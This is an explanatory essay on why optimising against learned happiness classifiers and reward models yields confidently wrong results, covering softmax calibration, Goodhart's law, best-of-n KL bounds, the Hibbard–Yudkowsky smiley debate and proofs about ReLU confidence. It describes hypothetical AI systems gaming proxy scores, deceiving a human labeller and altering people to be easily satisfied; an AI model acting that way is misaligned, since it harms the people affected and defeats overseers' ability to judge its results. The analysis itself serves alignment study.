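# How optimisation makes learned classifiers confidently wrong about vague concepts such as human happiness

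## Learned evaluators, training data and optimisation pressure

A classifier is a computer program that learns to sort new examples from ones people have already sorted. After training on many thousands of photographs labelled "happy" or "not happy", it can give any photograph a "happy" score. It can be right nearly every time on photographs like those it was trained on. Problems begin when someone uses a second system to find or make whatever scores highest. The highest-scoring input may be something no person would call happy, or something people have never agreed about, and the classifier may still put the probability of "happy" at 99%.

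Yudkowsky's *Happiness maximizer* describes in passing an early proposal for an AI that values human happiness, which started from a detector of smiling faces. Developers of language models now commonly use a similar approach. As *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes it, they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then optimise against its predictions.

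An evaluator is any learned model that scores how well an input fits a concept, such as a classifier or reward model. An optimiser is any process that searches for inputs the evaluator scores highly. Examples are evolutionary search, which breeds variants from the best scorers so far; gradient ascent, which changes an input in small steps that each raise the score; and a trained policy, which is a model trained to produce high-scoring outputs. The intended concept is what the people who supplied the labels meant the evaluator to recognise. The score is only a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for that concept.

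### From labels to confidence

*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of classifying a four-pixel image as a cat, a chicken or a dog. The label is three numbers, with a 1 for the right animal and a 0 for each of the others. For each animal, the classifier multiplies every pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant to get a raw score (logit). Suppose the scores are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all three. The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, so the probabilities are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The classifier therefore answers "chicken", and its confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer, is 69%. Large neural networks use many layers of computation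 to get the raw scores, but they usually still apply softmax as the last step.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a penalty called the cross-entropy loss. This is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct label. If the picture shows a chicken, the penalty is 0.37; if it shows a dog, 2.30. The penalty keeps shrinking after the answer is right. If some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly, scaling all the weights up lowers the penalty further and pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 without changing any answers. Doubling the three scores above raises the probability of "chicken" from 69% to 90%, with no new evidence from the picture.

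Softmax also cannot show that an input belongs to none of the categories, because it assumes that every input belongs to exactly one. The probabilities must add up to 1, and they depend only on the differences between the scores. Scores of −8, −2 and −9 might suggest that the input fits none of the categories, but softmax still gives "chicken", which scored −2, a probability of 99.7%. With two categories, such as "happy" and "not happy", a gap of 5 between the scores is enough for a probability of 99.3%.

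Learned classifiers can avoid overconfidence. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is correct on about 70% of the inputs to which it assigns 70% confidence. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a blurry photograph of a garment that could be a shirt (probability 0.6) or a T-shirt (probability 0.4). The expected penalty is lowest when the model outputs exactly those probabilities. Training therefore rewards appropriate uncertainty, provided that the training examples include ambiguous inputs and their labels reflect the ambiguity. Developers have to measure calibration, as they do accuracy, and they need data to do so.

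### What a good test score covers

Developers usually hold back some of the labelled examples during training and count the classifier's mistakes on them afterwards. Sound theory supports this practice. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* explains that, for many kinds of model, one can work out how many examples will keep the error on the training set within any chosen distance of the true error, whatever process generates the data. However, the true error is the error on further data from that same process. The range and frequency of inputs that the process produces is the training distribution, and the guarantee applies only to data drawn from it.

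A classifier's accuracy on its training distribution implies nothing about its accuracy elsewhere without an extra assumption. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates this with pictures of cats and dogs. Suppose the pictures stay the same, but every "cat" label becomes "dog" and vice versa. No quantity of unlabelled pictures could reveal the change, and a classifier that was nearly always right would become nearly always wrong. The chapter also gives more practical examples. A start-up developing a blood test for a disease of older men took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could easily have told the two groups apart with near-perfect accuracy, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways unrelated to the disease. Another company trained a roadside detector on images from a game engine. The detector did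 very well on further images from the engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture.

These are anecdotes without figures, and some classifiers do generalise to new material. But a score of 98% on held-out data is evidence only about inputs similar to that data.

### Judging what comes along, and searching for the top score

In all of these failures, the inputs changed for reasons unrelated to the score. This is passive use, in which the evaluator sorts whatever photographs arrive. If one photograph in five hundred wrongly gets an extremely high "happy" score, the error matters little to the album's owner, who finds a single odd picture.

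In active use, by contrast, the score influences which inputs the classifier receives. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender whose model has found that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default. The correlation may be real. But once the lender starts granting loans on that basis, applicants notice, and soon they all wear Oxfords without being any more creditworthy. The applicants are now optimising for the model's score. An evolutionary search or a policy in training does the same thing faster, and it doesn't have to guess the rule because it receives a score after every attempt.

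The general principle is Goodhart's law, which OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* words as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the original version in 1975, about statistical regularities that policymakers try to use for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a version better suited to machines, in which optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse, and distinguishes four forms of it. When the proxy score keeps rising while the intended quality falls, researchers call this overoptimisation.

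### Measuring the pressure

Optimisation pressure here means how far a search moves away from ordinary inputs towards high-scoring ones. The easiest optimiser to analyse is best-of-n selection, which draws n samples from a model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. There is no pressure when n = 1, and the pressure increases with n.

An evaluator might give one input in 500 a mistakenly high score, higher than it gives any genuine example. If its owner scores inputs without selecting among them, these inputs make up 0.2% of the total. If the owner instead keeps only the highest-scoring input from each random batch, they make up 0.8% of the inputs kept from batches of 4, about 12% from batches of 64, and about 86% from batches of 1,000. The evaluator and its accuracy on ordinary inputs are the same in every case.

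The usual measure of pressure is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares two probability distributions. Call the original one p and the one after optimisation q. For each output, take the ratio of its probability under q to its probability under p, take the logarithm, and average over outputs from q:

KL(q‖p) = average over q of log( q(y) / p(y) )

It is zero when nothing has changed, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. OpenAI offers a case that makes the number easier to picture. If someone keeps sampling until an output lands in a particular set, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the chance of landing there, so holding out for a one-in-a-hundred output costs 4.6 nats. Best-of-n does something close to taking the top 1/n of outputs, which suggests log n. The better formula is a little smaller:

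log n − (n − 1)/n

That is 0.6 nats for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64, and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The last figure is about the same as accepting only one output in 370.

Researchers long treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also lists it as a bound. Suppose a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the evaluator prefers 1. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns 1 almost every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the true divergence when each output is so improbable that the n samples rarely include duplicates, which is roughly the case for long passages of text. Because the formula is an upper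 bound, best-of-1,000 moves at most about 5.9 nats from the model's original distribution.

Best-of-n is a weak optimiser because its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. With models of the GPT-3 generation, on tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats by reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and error to raise its score) before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples to get that far. The two numbers are only loosely comparable, since a nat of reinforcement learning and a nat of best-of-n do not bring the same improvement. KL divergence measures how far the model's outputs have moved, but some other measurement is needed to tell whether they moved towards better outputs or towards the evaluator's mistakes.

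### What counts as happy

So far the intended concept has had a right answer for every input, such as whether a picture shows a chicken, but happiness is less clear-cut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) separates two senses of the word, a state of mind and a life that goes well for the person living it. Philosophers defend three main accounts of the first sense. Hedonists identify happiness with a person's balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Life satisfaction theorists identify it with a favourable attitude to one's life as a whole. The emotional state view identifies it with a person's overall emotional condition, roughly the opposite of depression or anxiety. The entry borrows the phrase "mongrel concept" for the ordinary notion, because people use the word for different things in different contexts, often with no clear idea which they mean.

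A hypothetical drug keeps a person in permanent bliss, with no side effects and an unlimited supply. The philosopher Nicholas D. Smith (2008) raised a similar case, an addict with a lifetime supply, in answer to a question about whether artificial happiness is worth having.

A hedonist would say this person is extremely happy, because their pleasant experience outweighs the unpleasant by as wide a margin as anyone could achieve.

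According to a life satisfaction theory, whether the person is happy depends on what the drug does to their thinking. If they can still look over their life and approve of it, they are happy. If the bliss leaves no room for reflection, they may have no attitude to their life as a whole, and then they are not happy, however good they feel. The case is less clear if the drug itself produces the approval. Critics of the theory already worry that people's reports of satisfaction shift with the weather or with finding a dime, and a drug has a much stronger influence than either.

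The emotional state view leaves out pleasures that do not move the person, so a drug that produced only intense sensation would not make anyone happy. One version includes joy, engagement (absorption, vitality) and what its proponents call attunement (tranquillity, confidence). A drug might produce joy while reducing engagement. Haybron, who defends a theory of this kind, also counts a person's "mood propensity", their disposition to experience some moods rather than others. This definition does not obviously settle whether someone with a permanent supply of the drug has a cheerful disposition or whether the cheerfulness should be attributed to the drug. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers reject the propensity clause altogether.

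When happiness means well-being, people tend to doubt that the drug provides it. Most people say they would not plug into Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that convincingly simulates any life, and most philosophers conclude that pleasant states of mind are not enough for a life to go well. L. W. Sumner's theory requires happiness to be informed and autonomous, so it implies that a person gains little from a drug like soma in Huxley's *Brave New World*.

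A concept is underspecified when its definition and examples leave the right label open in some cases. Adding ordinary photographs as examples won't settle those cases, because the accounts of happiness mostly agree about people at a wedding or a funeral. For most people, the practical difference between the hedonist and emotional state accounts is probably small. Somebody labelling such pictures never has to choose between the accounts, so the labels fit all of them equally well. Photographs also show facial expressions, and although smiling correlates with how happy people say they are, none of these accounts defines happiness as smiling.

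### Two ways of being wrongly certain

An evaluator can be highly confident that an input is an instance of a concept when people can plainly see that it is not. For example, a patch of coloured static might score 99% for "happy". Such an input is called a fooling input. A related kind of error involves adversarial examples, which are ordinary pictures that the evaluator mislabels after they are changed slightly. Experimenters can count fooling inputs by showing the highest-scoring inputs to people, and developers can at least try to correct the errors with more labels.

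Being certain where no settled answer exists is a different failure. If the person on the drug gets 99% for "happy", the error is the 99% confidence, since no inspection of the case will show that the label is false. The comparison with the blurry shirt is imperfect, because that photograph does show either a shirt or a T-shirt, and a sharper one would reveal which. A 60% for the drugged person could at most describe how people's judgements divide. Adding more labels does not fix this problem as it does for the static. A developer who adds a thousand pictures of drugged bliss to the training set, all labelled "happy", has in effect adopted the hedonist view of happiness.

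Optimising for the score does not steer the search away from either kind of input. The second kind is especially easy to reach when the score tracks pleasure, because the drugged person has close to the most pleasure a life could hold. This is also a case on which the accounts of happiness differ, although they agreed about the wedding.

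## The argument from happiness detectors, and the replies to it

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made the early proposal to build an AI's values on a happiness detector. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column in a computer graphics journal, Hibbard (2001) predicted that people would build intelligent machines within about a century, and asked what would keep them safe. He wanted the machines to love people rather than follow fixed laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, because he thought laws were always ambiguous and pictured a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. Engineers would first build relatively simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into far more intelligent ones, so that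 human happiness would reinforce a machine's behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it. The recogniser in this plan is an evaluator, and the more intelligent machine is an optimiser that works to raise the evaluator's score.

Hibbard warned that a machine that maximised a single number, such as average human happiness, might learn behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people, because each death would raise the average. He offered a mother's love as a better model, since a mother values each child and puts her energy where her children need it. He also wanted machines to predict future happiness, along with measures such as health and wealth. These precautions all concern how to use the recogniser's output, and Hibbard assumes in the column that the recogniser itself will be right.

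### Tiny smiling faces

In a book chapter that he circulated in draft in 2006, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the column as an example of technical failure. He argued that a network that had learned to tell smiling faces from frowning ones might also classify a tiny picture of a smiley as a smiling face. A superintelligence hard-wired to that network could then fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, which take far less matter than people do.

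Hibbard protested that this misrepresented him. In his email of 5 June 2006, he pointed out that he had never proposed the primitive neural networks whose failures the chapter described. He wrote that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, engineers will be able to build a recogniser that is more accurate than any person and that no picture of a smiley will fool. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario contradictory because it needs an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face. He also complained that Yudkowsky was attacking an idea Hibbard had given up. In a 2004 paper, Hibbard had replaced the hard-wired recogniser with one that keeps learning what people and their happiness look like, and is reinforced by the agreement of the people it currently recognises.

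This complaint is partly right. Hibbard's recogniser used voices and body language as well as faces, so "smile detector" is a caricature, and his email of 7 June repudiated hard-wiring outright. Yudkowsky kept the 2001 passage because he found nothing in the later papers as clear to outside readers, and he offered to add a footnote about the change. The caricature matters only if the richer recogniser, or one that keeps learning, avoids the same objection.

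### Telling things apart and classifying them

In his email of 12 June, Yudkowsky answered the charge of contradiction by distinguishing the ability to tell two images apart from the ability to classify them. Even a trivial program can tell a smiley from a smiling person, because the two images have different pixels. Classifying them means putting each on one side of a boundary, and nothing in an image marks which side it belongs on. Yudkowsky gives an example in *Magical Categories* (2008). The training data contain three smiles as positive examples and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. Later the AI meets a new smile, a few galaxies and some molecular smileys. One rule accepts the new smile and rejects the smileys, while another accepts both. Both rules fit every label in the training data.

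An enormous number of rules fit the examples. An image of four black or white pixels can take 16 forms, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, ways to assign yes or no to each form. Labelling ten of the forms leaves 64 rules that fit. For each of the six unlabelled forms, half of those rules give yes and half give no. For a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side, Yudkowsky counts 2^65,536 possible images, and 2 to the power of that number possible rules. The learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to settle on some rules rather than others, determines which of the fitting rules it learns. Even a planet-sized network would have the same problem if it had the same examples.

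Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story about a US Army network that was meant to spot camouflaged tanks but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He admitted he had never traced the story's source, and it circulates in incompatible versions, so it is not usable as evidence.

The AI in the scenario therefore need not be stupid. Because its builders fixed the recogniser early, the rest of the system may later learn everything about people, including what the builders meant, and still act to raise the recogniser's score. This is a good answer to the hard-wired plan of 2001, but answering the 2004 revision takes a further step, which Yudkowsky had supplied in an email of 6 June. While an AI is weak, it cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody labels one "not a smile". Once it can make them, it makes so many that they outweigh its programmers' frowns.

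Hibbard's best reply, in his email of 15 June, was that people constantly rely on agreeing about how to classify things, which is how they know what others mean. He argued that an AI rewarded for agreeing with people will learn their consensus, and that people agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley is not a human. Yudkowsky had already objected that the AI must also recognise agreement, so it might fill the world with tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" By this point the two men disagreed about whether people can correct an evaluator faster than an optimiser finds its mistakes. This was measurable, but neither had any measurements. Hibbard had asked for a fairer test scenario and listed six conditions for it. The first was that the AI recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human and continually relearns how to do so, which assumes what was in dispute.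 Others dealt with how to add up the scores, for example by counting the dead as maximally unhappy.

### Where consensus gives out

Hibbard granted that people disagree about some cases and that no AI could agree with everyone about those cases. He knew that happiness was one of the vaguer concepts. The abstract of his 2002 paper, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, mentions "ambiguities of human happiness". He expected machines to handle these by simulating human social life in detail.

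Even "smile" has no single boundary, because the right label depends on what the label is for. Yudkowsky remarked that someone sorting artworks might find it obvious that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. For an AI that is supposed to make people happy, a painted smile should not count. New technology also creates cases that no earlier examples settle. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose family fought in court over ending her life support. Any number of photographs of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not show whether ending it would be murder, because nobody at the time had to consider the question.

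One such case arose in the 2006 exchanges, when a correspondent suggested that the AI could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) replied by choosing between accounts of happiness. He said that there is a form of happiness other than drug-induced ecstasy, and cited psychologists' distinction between hedonic happiness, which is pleasure, and eudaimonic happiness, which is closer to living well.

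Six years later he admitted a mistake, though not the one Yudkowsky alleged. His later papers had made long-term life satisfaction the target. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) concluded that an AI with this target would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, and he declared the smiley argument moot. The error he conceded is more instructive about vague concepts, because any person would reject a molecular smiley, but someone whom an AI has altered to be content with any life may be sincerely satisfied. Philosophical accounts of happiness disagree about whether that person is happy, much as they do about the person on the permanent drug.

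### The argument step by step

Without the galaxy and the smileys, the argument runs as follows.

1. People train an evaluator on labelled examples of happiness taken from the world as it is.
2. Many rules fit those labels equally well and disagree about situations unlike the examples.
3. The rule that the evaluator learns departs from the intended concept in some of those situations.
4. In some of the places where it departs, the score is higher than any genuinely happy person would get, or equally high at much lower cost.
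5. An optimiser seeks the highest score it can get and is strong enough to reach those places.
6. Nobody corrects the evaluator in time.

It follows that the optimiser will produce situations that score as extremely happy and that people would either reject or disagree about.

The premise that many rules fit the labels is a matter of arithmetic. Where a learned rule goes wrong, and whether its errors score higher than genuine cases, depends on the learning method and has to be established by experiments or proofs about that method. Whether correction keeps pace with the search is also an empirical question. The fifth premise depends partly on design, because developers decide whether to build a system that seeks the highest score. People can measure how far its search gets only after it is built.

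Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) restated the problem with an example closer to engineering in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. An AI has to make screwdrivers after being trained on 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. Its owners want an average screwdriver, but an extremely tiny one may be cheaper to make, and the simplest rule that fits the examples may count it as a screwdriver. The most important negative examples are the edge cases the AI finds as it searches for something to make, and these are often rare or missing in the training set.

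The obvious remedy is to label whatever the search finds and train again, but Taylor and colleagues saw two obstacles. First, people may find "weird" examples difficult to judge, so the new labels may be wrong. Second, many models of the time, including neural networks, still misclassified other weird examples even after developers had added many correctly labelled ones. The first obstacle is worse for happiness, because some strange cases have no correct label. Taylor and colleagues suggested looking for conservative concepts, which exclude atypical instances, but conceded that nobody yet knew what a reasonable one would be.

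It also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why these solutions tend to be strange. If an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values. A recogniser that responds to the shape of a mouth doesn't constrain the mouth's size, its material or whether it belongs to a living person. If smaller mouths take fewer resources to make, the optimiser will make them small.

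Image classifiers were an early example of this. Someone can start with any image and adjust it repeatedly to raise a network's "dog" score. DeepDream, a Google program from 2015, made surreal pictures in a similar way. The kind of image this produces is nicknamed "Maximum Dog", and nobody would pick it as the best picture of a dog. In this case, people can look at the image and reject it.

Other searches end in something that people would approve of. Taylor and colleagues describe an AI that learns the goal of putting a sandwich in a room, using training data from a camera, a weighing scale and a person with a button. A printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera, a rock of the right weight on the scale and a deceived person would fit that data equally well. Stuart Armstrong's "siren worlds" (2014) are whole futures with the same problem. He imagined people searching through possible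 futures and choosing by a limited set of indicators. A malicious designer could make a terrible future that looked irresistible on those indicators. Armstrong worried more that no designer is needed, because a thorough enough search for the best-looking future will pick out ones that look good at the expense of being good. He recommended searching less thoroughly. Quantilisers, which choose at random among the better options, later made a similar idea precise.

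Almost every combination of pixels is meaningless, so it seems plausible that a strong search over pixels would end at plain nonsense far more often than at a disputed case, and would reach disputed cases mainly after developers had patched the evaluator to reject the nonsense. This is less plausible for an optimiser that acts on people, since a disputed case such as the permanent drug may be its easiest way to a high score.

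### Learning a face and maximising one

In 2022 Katja Grace, who studies the prospects and risks of AI, challenged the claim that learned rules will depart from the intended concept in ways that matter. Yudkowsky had argued in 2009 that human values missing one important component could lead to a worthless future. Grace compared values with faces, which are also intricate. Image generators learn from examples to produce faces of people who do not exist, without leaving out anything important. She suggested that machine learning might acquire human values equally well.

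Critics replied that generating a typical face differs from maximising a face score. A generator turns random numbers into a picture that resembles its training photographs, and setting those numbers to zero, their most probable value, gives an ordinary face. An AI that selects futures by their score is maximising, so the comparable test would be to find the image that gets the highest "face" score from a classifier. Similarly, the most probable essay might be a single word, which is little use to someone who wants an excellent essay. They need a way of scoring essays that stays reliable when a search is looking for the highest-scoring one.

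Grace's defenders reasonably replied that learned models could capture what matters about faces, as she had claimed, even if a classifier breaks down under an intensive search. They added that safe AI may not require evaluators that never break down. Developers could also build planners the way they build image generators, with one model supplying realistic plans and an evaluator steering among them, so that the evaluator's score would not determine the result alone. The critics accepted that this method produces good faces, but they attributed its success to faces being common in the training images. They predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would give poor or nightmarish results when an evaluator steered it towards faces. Plans for a much better world might be just as far from anything in the training data.

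Some face generators do involve an optimiser working against a learned evaluator. In a generative adversarial network, a discriminator learns to tell real photographs from generated ones while a generator learns to raise the discriminator's score. This works because the discriminator keeps training on whatever the generator produces. If only the generator kept training, the pictures would probably turn strange. This arrangement resembles Hibbard's 2004 revision, but there is a large difference in that the developers know for certain which photographs are real, while nobody has a comparable record of which lives are happy.

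So the faces are good evidence that a learner can learn a complicated concept from examples when people agree on how to label them. They are weak evidence about which inputs the learner will score highest, and even weaker evidence about concepts whose boundaries people dispute.

### Agents that do not pursue the score

In 2022, Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, challenged the premise that the AI seeks the highest score. He doubted that anyone would find an evaluator able to withstand a powerful search for its errors, and concluded that developers should stop designing agents that conduct such a search. In one of his examples, a mother wants her child to work hard at school. He compares a child who comes to care about working hard with one who comes to care about his mother's judgement that he works hard. Only the second has a reason to look for ways to mislead her, even if the first has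 only a rough idea of what hard work is.

On this view, an evaluator can help train an AI without becoming its goal. An AI that learned to value people's happiness this way would have no reason to look for molecular smileys, even if the evaluator would give them a top score. Turner added that such an AI would have reason to avoid plans likely to fool its own judgement, as a sensible person might avoid a persuasive cult.

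This is a serious objection to the original scenario, in which a superintelligence works directly for the recogniser's approval. It helps less with the problem in training, because reinforcement learning applies optimisation pressure whether or not the finished model pursues high scores. OpenAI observed that quality fell beyond about 10 nats of reinforcement learning, and this result does not depend on the model pursuing reward. Best-of-n selection picks the highest-scoring output by definition. Turner's proposal also relies on training to produce the first child rather than the second, and whether it does is an empirical question.

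### How exact the concept has to be

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a more recent reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how closely an AI's motives must match human concepts. Carlsmith, who was then about to join the AI company Anthropic, accepts that if an AI has long-term goals that aren't exactly right and optimises for them extremely hard, the resulting world will be roughly worthless to people. But he thinks developers should instead aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power. Safety would then depend mainly on judgements about actions, such as whether an action involves lying, and he argues that these can tolerate more error than a ranking of all possible futures.

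Carlsmith uses pictures of cats as an analogy. Image models are vulnerable to adversarial examples that would fool no human, so they evidently do not classify cats quite as people do. They can still be reliable enough for real use, even on unfamiliar pictures, and people do not agree about every picture either. Carlsmith compares two tasks. In the first, a system identifies all the pictures in a set that contain cats and chooses one of them. In the second, it identifies all the options in a set that fit a common-sense reading of its instructions and chooses one of them. He suspects that training can achieve good results on unfamiliar material in both tasks, though he says he is no expert on the evidence about images.

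Both tasks ask for any acceptable item. If the first asked for the picture with the highest "cat" score, it would put the classifier under the same pressure that produces Maximum Dog. Carlsmith's proposal avoids much of this pressure, but he acknowledges that some would return. An AI told to make money and not to lie has an incentive to find profitable actions that fall just outside its concept of lying. He uses "schmonesty" for a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. An AI motivated by schmonesty is safe only if its search for profit does not lead it to a case where the difference is disastrous.

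He also has a good reply to the counting argument. If the number of rules that fit the data made good generalisation impossible, it would do so for all machine learning, but learned systems often handle new material well. Current models also learn from vast amounts of human writing, which gives them concepts such as honesty early in training, though an AI can understand a concept without being motivated by it. Counting the rules therefore shows that errors are possible, but not how common they are. Even rare errors matter, though, when an optimiser searches for the highest score.

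Carlsmith still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs to turn down power if they have strange drives, and he wants far higher standards of reliability than people apply to image models. He proposes experiments that train a system on one distribution of pictures or options and then observe its choices on others. To test the argument about happiness detectors, experimenters would also have to make the system search for the highest-scoring option, then compare its errors with those it makes when it can choose any acceptable option.

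## Why classifiers can be certain far from their training data: the proofs

Counting the rules that fit a set of labels does not show which of them a network will learn, but one result covers every rule that a large family of networks could learn. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that these networks become practically certain of their answers far enough out in almost any direction. The proof is short and mostly uses the geometry of straight lines.

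### Networks made of straight pieces

The family is named after the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network stacks many layers of these units, and a final layer without the cut-off at zero turns the last set of outputs into one raw score for each class.

For any given input, each unit is either on or off. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so each class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A network with N units has at most 2^N such patterns, so the possible inputs divide into finitely many regions, each with a single linear formula for each class score. The regions have flat sides and are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in a region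 stays inside it. Networks with convolutional layers, skip connections and the usual kinds of pooling also divide their inputs in this way, so the description fits many of the standard image classifiers of the time.

### Following a ray outwards

Multiplying all the numbers in any input x by a factor α gives a new input, αx. As α grows, αx moves outwards along a ray from the origin, the input whose numbers are all zero. For a photograph, this amounts to increasing the brightness without limit.

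The ray cannot return to a region after leaving it, because the straight line between the two visits would have to stay inside the region. There are only finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, one formula gives the score of every class:

score of class k = α (v_k · x) + a_k

Here v_k is the row of weights for class k in this region's formula, v_k · x is the sum of those weights times the numbers in x, and a_k is a constant. Let k be the class for which v_k · x is largest. Its lead over any other class j is

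lead over j = α (v_k · x − v_j · x) + (a_k − a_j)

The first bracket is positive, so the lead grows in proportion to α while the constants stay fixed. The softmax probability of class k is 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−lead)), where the sum runs over the other classes. Every term in that sum shrinks towards zero as α grows, so the confidence tends to 1.

The argument needs one class to score strictly higher than the others, so the theorem assumes that no region's formula contains two identical rows. If two classes had the same row, the gap between their scores would stay the same however far out the input moved. Even when the rows differ, two classes can tie for the lead in a particular direction, but this almost never happens in a direction picked at random. The theorem therefore covers almost every input.

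The proof does not depend on the labels, the training method or the network's accuracy. A network with random weights would behave the same way, so high confidence far from the data is not evidence that the network has learned anything about the inputs there.

Hein and colleagues thought that a normally trained network would hardly ever have identical rows unless its output was constant. A later experiment partly supports this view. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, took several classifiers trained on ten kinds of small photographs, started from pictures of other things, and moved away from them in 100 random directions. Most of the classifiers reached maximal confidence on average, including some that had been suitably unsure about the starting pictures. One exception was GOOD, a network trained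 by a special method to keep its confidence low on unfamiliar inputs. In every distant region that Meinke and colleagues examined, all the units in GOOD's last hidden layer were off, so its class scores were constant and its rows were all zero, and therefore identical. This shows that the condition can fail, though nobody has shown that it fails for GOOD in every direction.

### A one-number smile classifier

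Suppose that a "happy" classifier receives a single number s, the strength of a person's smile in standard deviations above or below the average. All the training photographs have values between −2 and 2. The classifier has learned a raw score of 2s for "happy" and 0 for "not happy", so the probability of "happy" is

1 / (1 + e^(−2s))

The classifier's confidence is 98.2% at s = 2, the edge of the data. At s = 10 it is within about two parts in a billion of certainty, although no training photograph showed a smile close to that value.

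Adding a single ReLU unit that switches on at s = 2 can change the classifier without changing its output on any training photograph. If the score for "happy" becomes 2s − 2·max(0, s − 2), it stops rising at 4, and the confidence stays at 98.2% however strong the smile. The condition on rows excludes this case. If the score becomes 2s − 3·max(0, s − 2), it falls steadily beyond s = 2 and turns negative after s = 6. At s = 10 this classifier assigns a probability of 98.2% to the person *not* being happy, and by s = 20 the probability it assigns to "happy" is less than one in a million.

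The falling classifier satisfies the theorem, but an optimiser searching for the highest "happy" score would do no harm with it. "Not happy" scores higher at both ends of the scale, so the search would stop at s = 2, among the strongest smiles in the training data. The theorem guarantees certainty about some class, but not necessarily the one whose score is being maximised. With many features there are many directions to search, and "happy" would probably be the higher-scoring class in some of them, but the theorem does not prove this.

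Which of the three classifiers a network learns depends on its inductive bias. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) give some evidence about that bias in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*. They trained small ReLU networks with a single numerical input to reproduce a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Outside the training data, the networks typically continued the trend they had at its edge. If this holds for classifiers too, we should expect the first version, which rises for ever.

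### Classifiers that lose confidence with distance

Some learned classifiers do become uncertain far from their training data. A radial basis function network places a bump on each training example and gives each class its own bump heights. A class's score is the sum of its bumps, and each bump fades quickly with distance. Far from all the examples, every score is close to zero, so each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K.

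Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training example, γ a number that sets how narrow the bumps are, and A the largest total difference in bump heights between any two classes. The probability of every class is within ε of 1/K once

r² ≥ (1/γ) · log( A / log(1 + Kε) )

A smile classifier of this kind might have a "happy" score with a bump of height 4 at s = 2 and one of height −4 at s = −2, with γ = 1. Then A = 8, and the formula guarantees a probability within one percentage point of 50% when s is above about 4.5. The table compares this classifier with the three ReLU versions.

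| Probability of "happy" | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 6 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, rising | 88.1% | 98.2% | 99.8% | 99.9994% | 99.9999998% |
| ReLU, flat beyond 2 | 88.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| ReLU, falling beyond 2 | 88.1% | 98.2% | 95.3% | 50% | 1.8% |
| Radial basis | 81.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

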